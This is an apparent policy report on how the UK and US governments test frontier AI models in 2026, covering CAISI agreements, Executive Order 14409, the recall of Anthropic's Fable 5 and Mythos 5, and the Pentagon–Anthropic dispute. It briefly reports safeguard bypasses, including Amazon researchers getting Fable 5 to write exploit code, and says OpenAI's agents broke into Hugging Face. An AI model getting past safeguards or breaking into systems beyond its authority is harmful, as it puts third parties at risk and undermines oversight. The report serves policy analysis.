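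After the accidents of summer 2026, ministers began to talk about legislation again. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in a speech in October. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied that the speech contained no new power, timetable or obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

A week later the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described its aim as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it much more broadly. She argued that if an energy company used an AI model, the developer could count as a critical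 supplier wherever it was based, and ministers could inspect it, require tests and impose sanctions. Smith also warned about the downsides of regulation, citing GovAI research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union.

The amendment would be a real change if Smith is right, but much depends on regulations that ministers have not yet written. A bill about essential services may also do little to help test models that no British company has started to use. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, along with the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt a release. The committee recommended new laws, including a duty on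 developers to prevent harm.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would try to agree common international standards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 before introducing dedicated AI legislation. Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. In the meantime, he asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with evaluation in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The G20 leaders' summit is not until November 2027, so AISI will probably depend on voluntary access for at least another year.

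A British access law would let ministers penalise a developer that refused access for its own convenience. It would be less useful if the situation of September 2026 were repeated, because the British government might then be fining a company for doing what the American government had asked. In that case, an understanding with the American government would probably help AISI more than a law would.

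## Pre-release testing agreements in the United States

Most frontier developers are American, so the US government has legal powers over them that Britain lacks, but its testing programme began with voluntary agreements. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, and the two sides would study how to measure and reduce the models' risks.

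OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements during a growing push for regulation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) cites a controversial California bill as an example. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the federal requirement to report test results. The testing continued anyway, as it did in Britain when a law looked unlikely.

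The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart, AISI, on feedback to the two companies. In late 2024, the institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and then OpenAI's o1.

### From safety institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name in June 2025. MeriTalk quotes him complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The renamed centre stayed within NIST and kept its agreements with developers, although Lutnick's statement had sounded like the end of safety testing.

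The Commerce Department also gave CAISI the new task of evaluating rival countries' AI systems for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour. NIST reports that CAISI has since assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. CAISI can therefore test such models without an agreement, but only once they are available to everyone.

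In an early example of what developers can gain from government testing, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and CAISI's demonstration attack got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of the company's own account. This is a good example of voluntary cooperation, but it was an easy case because the repair was quick and OpenAI had its reputation with customers to protect. A finding that called for a three-month delay would test the relationship more.

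On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Of the six most important frontier developers, only Meta was missing from CAISI's announcements. CAISI had also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect Trump administration priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST gave no details of the changes in its announcement.

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, do research with the developers and share information with them. NIST describes the intended result as "voluntary product improvements". Neither announcement mentions a power to set a pass mark, delay a launch, or penalise a developer that ignores CAISI's advice.

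The total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 measures activity and access, not how often a test changed a model. Like AISI's total, it includes tests done both before and after release.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

In spring 2026 the administration began work on a more formal process. Officials argued for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory it should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that President Trump called off the first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days for government review, down from up to 90 in the May draft.

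Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the review. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to design the process. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, was only one of the bodies they had to consult.

| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
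|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | A classified benchmark of cyber capability. The NSA director decides which models are "covered frontier models" | Where the threshold lies, and how a developer could contest a decision |
| 3(b)(i) | Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered | What happens if a developer never asks |
| 3(b)(ii) | Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | How long the trusted partners have it before the public does |
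| 3(b)(iii) | Developers and the government work together to select the trusted partners | Who decides if they disagree |
| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits | What officials can do under other laws |

The threshold in clause 3(a) concerns only cyber capability. It would not cover a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, although CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

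The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to other trusted partners, who then have their own early access. News reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The order therefore permits a total delay longer than 30 days, if the developer agrees to it. For example, suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and trusted partners receive it on 31 March. If those partners need three weeks to repair their own systems, the public gets the model on 21 April, 51 days after the review began.

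A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so giving it to trusted partners first lets defenders repair their systems. The order also asks officials to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get suitable tools, including covered models. It creates a clearinghouse through which the government and companies can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

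The order requires the government to protect a developer's secrets, but under section 5 it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. If officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer probably could not sue them under the order, but it could refuse to cooperate next time.

Clause 3(c) prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme, but it does not remove any powers Congress has given them elsewhere.

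### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On the evening of 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

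The directive had legal force. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to frontier models. Although the directive concerned foreigners, it in effect recalled a product from the American market as well.

By Anthropic's account, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried eight other models, most of them its own older ones, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall models over a bypass this narrow,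 nearly all new frontier releases would stop.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, and the government's letter gave no details that could be used to check Anthropic's account. The government's motives may also have been mixed. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, citing the news agency UPI, reported that the restrictions followed a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. Awkwardly for the government, its own experts had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Cooperating with that testing did not prevent Anthropic from losing the model three days after release.

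Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government's intervention thus changed a safeguard, but the benefit was probably small if weaker models could already do the same thing.

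On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models" and to report malicious activity, according to the Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

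Anthropic published its own list of commitments the same day. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised designated agencies expanded early access to the models and their safeguards. It also promised to:

- assign technical staff to work alongside government testers
- tell the government quickly about serious ways of bypassing its safeguards
- provide computing power for government testing and research
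- show officials its reports on malicious users before publishing them

Some of this continued nearly two years of existing work, so not all of it resulted from the directive. The offers of staff and computing power could still help CAISI a great deal because its budget is small.

The episode also showed that there was no agreed way to judge the severity of a bypass. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a scale. Their proposal scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the technique in the Amazon report would have scored low on the first measure. If government and industry had already shared such a scale, they could have discussed the technique's score before the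 models went offline.

### A limited launch for GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, had asked the company to start with a small group of users. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

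On 26 June about 20 companies received access. Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had told the government about it. The Hindustan Times quotes Sam Altman as saying of the government's approach, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," which is more consistent with Axios' account.

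CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then set the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted," and added that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

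OpenAI also called its cooperation voluntary. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had disputed the export order but had to obey it. OpenAI said it had accepted the preview as the quickest route to a wide release, but that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

The government changed how OpenAI released GPT-5.6, but it is unclear whether the tests also changed the model. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards before the preview and planned to adjust them during it, partly in response to users whose legitimate requests the safeguards blocked.

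### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August it discussed the framework at the White House with leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and the companies agreed to it. The June order is public, but the White House did not publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended or heard about the briefing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account.

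| Subject | Documented in the June order | Reported about the August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access | Up to 30 days before release, with the model as close to launch-ready as possible |
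| Reviewers | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several parts of government |
| Security | Protection against leaks and misuse by insiders | High-security sites, detailed access logs and limits on the developer's own employees |
| Open-weight models | No exclusion | Apparently left out |

A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If so, a developer may not know whether the framework covers its next model until the government tells it.

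The reported preference for nearly finished models means that testers examine something close to what the public will use, so their results are less likely to be out of date at launch. But by then the developer has probably scheduled the launch and promised the model to customers. The developer can still add a filter fairly easily, but retraining the model to remove a dangerous ability could take much longer.

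The reported limits on employees could make the review much more burdensome for developers. Companies use unreleased models for their own research and programming, so losing one for a month could slow work on its successor. The limits would also have a safety benefit, because a review that covers only public release doesn't address how a company uses a model internally. An unreleased model was partly responsible for OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July.

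The apparent exclusion of open-weight models is harder to justify on safety grounds. A company can add safeguards to a closed model after release or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do neither, so testing before release is especially valuable. The exclusion may reflect the limits of a voluntary American scheme. Nolan points out that Washington worries most about open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and those Chinese companies have little reason to submit models to the NSA.

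### Reviews since August

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest public example of a model reviewed under the August framework. Altman confirmed the review and called it productive. He told Axios that the process was not mandatory but that "we of course did it" (also quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

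No public evidence shows that the review changed the release. OpenAI had announced beforehand that only a group of testers would initially get Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. It had also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. Government testers may have influenced these steps, but OpenAI had other reasons to take them. Its safety framework required stronger protection at the critical level, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face less than two months earlier.

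Other models have probably gone through a review too. When the White House asked developers in September to delay British access, an American official said reviewing models first had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint. At that point, Anthropic had given access to Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, but it did not publicly attribute this limit to a review. CBS News notes that neither the government nor the developers have to publish results or even disclose that a review took place.

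### Who directs the testers

CAISI's leadership was unstable while its work became more important. Chris Fall became director in April 2026 and resigned three months later. The Commerce Department gave no reason. It appointed Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, as acting director. Raman already led the department office that oversees CAISI, so he was now both running and supervising the centre.

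The White House was also taking more control. Around April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage CAISI jointly. Their offices later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. In October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The same month, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government.

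Bringing the testers closer to the people who act on their results could shorten reviews and prevent agencies from giving developers conflicting instructions. It could also make technical findings easier to distort. Developers might share less with a scientist whose superior could ask them to delay a launch, or who answers to an administration in a public dispute with them. CAISI has few ways to reassure developers, since it depends on their goodwill and the White House can reassign its staff.

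### Cooperation or licensing

The White House describes these arrangements as a partnership. Its *Fact Sheet* on the June order says that the administration does not pick winners and losers and that the president is working "hand-in-hand" with industry, unlike the Biden administration, whose regulation it calls "top-down". The White House's legal argument is that the order rules out mandatory licensing, so tests and meetings are voluntary and companies can release what they like.

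Adam Thierer, who studies technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything from the Biden administration. His claim about the burden on developers is plausible. Biden's order made companies report on their models but did not delay a release, while Trump's officials have already delayed one launch and forced the withdrawal of two other models.

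Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules for advanced AI, supports enforceable oversight but objects to secrecy. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," the group wrote. In September it and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than 25 organisations from the left and right in asking the White House to publish the framework. Publication might not satisfy Thierer, who also objects to the burden the framework imposes.

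Smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. An exempt company avoids the delay but can't show a cautious bank or hospital that officials have examined its model. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House generally left these developers out of its conversations about the framework. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model.

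Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The June order instead lets the NSA director decide which models count and classifies the benchmark. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to do well on them and attackers might learn from them. There seems to be much less reason to keep secret the number of days allowed, the reviewing agencies or a procedure for appeals.

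The White House is right that the order itself creates no licence, but Lutnick's public statements make the practice look less voluntary. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes him as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fable 5 was under a legal export restriction at the time, so "approve" was accurate and does not prove that other models need permission. But GPT-5.6 was under no such restriction, and a source told Axios that before its launch Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

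OpenAI could legally have refused to limit GPT-5.6, but it agreed while Anthropic's models were still under export controls. Segerson and Miceli's model helps explain why. Suppose each day of delay harms a developer equally whether its AI model is new or already on sale. Accepting a 13-day limited preview then makes sense if the developer thinks refusal carries at least a 0.68 chance (13 ÷ 19) of a 19-day recall, the eventual length of Fable 5's. But a recall also lets down customers who have built products on the model. If that makes each day of a recall three times as harmful to the developer, the chance needs to be only about 0.23 (13 ÷ 57). These figures are illustrative, since OpenAI could not have known either length in advance. The calculation also overstates the harm from the preview, because about 20 companies could use the model during it.

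In most studies of voluntary agreements, the shadow of hierarchy comes from a possible future law. American developers now have to consider a power that officials already hold and have used within hours, explaining their reasons only in outline. CAISI's agreements still look like a network by the tests set out earlier, because each side has something the other wants and a developer can withdraw. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 was closer to a hierarchy, because the government set the main condition and could have made refusal very damaging for the developer.

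Under this kind of pressure, developers have given the government earlier access and more help. It is less clear that the pressure has made models safer, partly because a developer that does not know what triggers a recall cannot direct its effort at the right problem. After the government recalled its models, Anthropic said that the government should have the power to block releases, under a statute with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

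## Government purchasing and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The federal government, as a customer, clashed with Anthropic a few months before the export control directive forced the company's models offline. The White House, AISI and CAISI usually wanted more safeguards when they negotiated with developers, but the Pentagon wanted fewer. It had a large contract, a choice of suppliers and the power to blacklist a company that refused.

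### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to expand its use of AI across the department. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling. Much of what happened next is on record because Anthropic sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin, draws on three months of emails between the two sides.

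The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's models, on looser terms than the public gets. By January 2026 these terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development. But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and kills its targets without a human decision. Both bans were in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

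Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the bans. It could not see what the military typed into Claude Gov, and it could not alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon had installed. The bans were promises by the military, and Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or a confession.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording from December until early March.

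On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule by instructing officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services. After that, Michael could not easily exempt Anthropic without undermining his boss's policy.

An operation abroad that month, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, added to the distrust. An Anthropic executive had asked one of the Pentagon's software suppliers about Claude's part in the operation, and Michael later cited the question as evidence that Anthropic might interfere with military work. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

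Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, the law behind President Biden's reporting duty, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too risky to use and the second that the government needed it.

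Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Agencies began to comply that evening. Offices in the Commerce Department removed Claude from their systems in early March, but the department's CAISI kept its testing agreement with the company.

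### The designations of March

After the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws on 3 March. The laws were 10 U.S.C. 3252, which protects national security systems from sabotage, and 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The government normally reserves the label for companies with links to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

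Michael was still trying to make a deal with Anthropic on 4 March, two days after he described the company as a hostile party in his memorandum. He sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic stood to lose far more than its Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year. The company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because defence contractors and other agencies would leave too. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the contract's maximum annual value. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

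This difference in scale helps show what kind of relationship it was. Until February, the Pentagon and Anthropic bargained as buyer and seller, and each could walk away. Buying elsewhere is an ordinary use of a customer's power, but a buyer that tells thousands of other companies to stop dealing with the seller is punishing refusal, which is characteristic of a hierarchy.

### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

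The Pentagon's main argument was that the president and Congress, whom voters elect, should decide what the armed forces may do, rather than company executives, who answer to investors. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, argued that a supplier cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". An officer planning a mission also needs to know in advance that each tool will work. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either ban.

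Suppose dozens of drones attack a base, and the only effective defence has to fire faster than a person can approve each shot. Lawyers could reasonably debate whether that counts as lethal autonomous warfare, but commanders would not want to discuss it with a supplier during the attack. If the Pentagon accepts one company's list of forbidden uses, other suppliers may also write their own, and commanders would have to remember which uses are allowed for each model. Developers can also change their policies, as most have done with their safety frameworks, so a company may later forbid a use that it permitted when the military built a system.

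Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each ban. Its reason for banning lethal autonomous warfare was that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Amodei told Michael that the proposals came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. A buyer would normally want this kind of warning from a manufacturer.

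Amodei defended the surveillance ban on the grounds that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully obtain people's location records, purchases and public posts, but until recently it would have needed a huge number of analysts to combine them into a profile of every resident of a city. A model can do much of that work cheaply. A contract that permits any lawful use protects people only as well as the law does, and the government's own lawyers are the first to interpret the law.

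If the Pentagon had no interest in either use, the bans would have restricted it little. It could reply that it objected to a company having the final say, whatever the subject. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to one, but it doesn't justify stopping an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to write its payroll software.

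Anthropic and the Pentagon could have compromised on weapons, because a ban based on poor reliability could expire once a model passed an agreed test. Their disagreement over surveillance was harder to settle by contract. Congress could have settled it by deciding how far the government may go in using AI to analyse Americans' data, but it had not, so the two sides argued about it in a purchasing negotiation.

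### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March, as the two laws required. In San Francisco, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

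| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Need for a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No |
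| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin held that section 3252 deals with hidden attacks on military systems, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. She wrote that an "IT vendor does not become a potential adversary" by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly.

The government's technical case had also weakened during the lawsuit. Michael's memorandum described a black box that Anthropic could disable or alter during an operation. The government later backed away from that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version of the model. But the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before they install it, and Lin noted that many other suppliers could also try to get something past those tests. The government admitted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

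The Pentagon had skipped steps too. The law required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available and to explain this to Congress. He asserted that they were not, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered the alternatives. The department's regulations called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

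On free speech, Lin concluded that the government would not have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. The two bans had been in place for two years without causing concern, and nobody in the government had recorded a supply chain worry about Anthropic before the dispute became public. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Hegseth had accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied the company a chance to respond before the measures took effect.

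MeriTalk lists eight agencies besides the Pentagon, including the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, whose orders to stop using Anthropic's products the judge found unlawful. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. The Pentagon could still choose a different supplier by normal means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

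The Washington case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), depended largely on the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law. The law covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product in a way that impairs its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

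The majority thought the Pentagon's fear was reasonable because Claude had already refused some requests from government users. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports more than one such case. At least one of them is weak evidence about Claude Gov. In 2025, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

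The majority also accepted that Hegseth had no less intrusive option. The National Law Review explains that it approved of his choice to make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. It noted that the department had tolerated years of advocacy for AI safety and had kept trying to do business with the company even after Anthropic published articles favouring limits on AI.

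Both courts knew that the Pentagon had continued to negotiate. The majority in Washington concluded from this that officials did not mind the company's opinions, while Lin concluded that they did not really believe the company was dangerous. Her explanation seems to fit the events of late February better, since a department worried only about a contract term could have let the contract lapse. The majority's account is still plausible for the narrower exclusion, because a buyer that cannot accept a supplier's terms has a reason to keep that supplier's product out of its contractors' systems too.

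Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts, such as sabotage, and should cover only similarly subversive or deceptive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a risk for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials disliked. According to the National Law Review, the ruling could even cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills.

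Almost every safeguard that frontier developers have promised fits the majority's definition. A developer deliberately changes what a model will do when it trains the model to refuse questions about nerve agents or adds a filter against cyberattacks. The NSA and CAISI review such safeguards and sometimes ask for stronger ones, while the Pentagon can now treat them as grounds for exclusion. The defence secretary must still determine that an exclusion is necessary for national security, so most developers are probably safe from exclusion most of the time. But that depends on the secretary's judgement, to which the courts have so far deferred heavily.

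On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's argument that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers nearly every government contractor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a narrower purpose. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the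 executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the exclusion did in practice

Contractors may not use Claude "as part of the performance of" a Pentagon contract that includes the ban. It is unclear whether the ban covers an accounting program that runs on Claude, or a tool that the same employees use for military and civilian work. The National Law Review predicts that some contractors will avoid the question by dropping Anthropic altogether. If many do, the lawful exclusion could achieve part of what Hegseth intended with his unlawful boycott.

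The damage to Anthropic as a whole has been much smaller than it feared. The appeals court noted reports that the company's valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Lin had rejected a similar argument a month earlier because her March order had blocked the broadest measures before they could do their full harm. Anthropic could afford to refuse, but refusal might have cost it far more without a court's help, and a smaller developer might not have survived long enough to get a ruling.

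The government also kept working with Anthropic after labelling it a risk. The military used Claude in operations during the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker. According to news reports in April, the NSA and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model. Michael called Mythos a separate national security matter.

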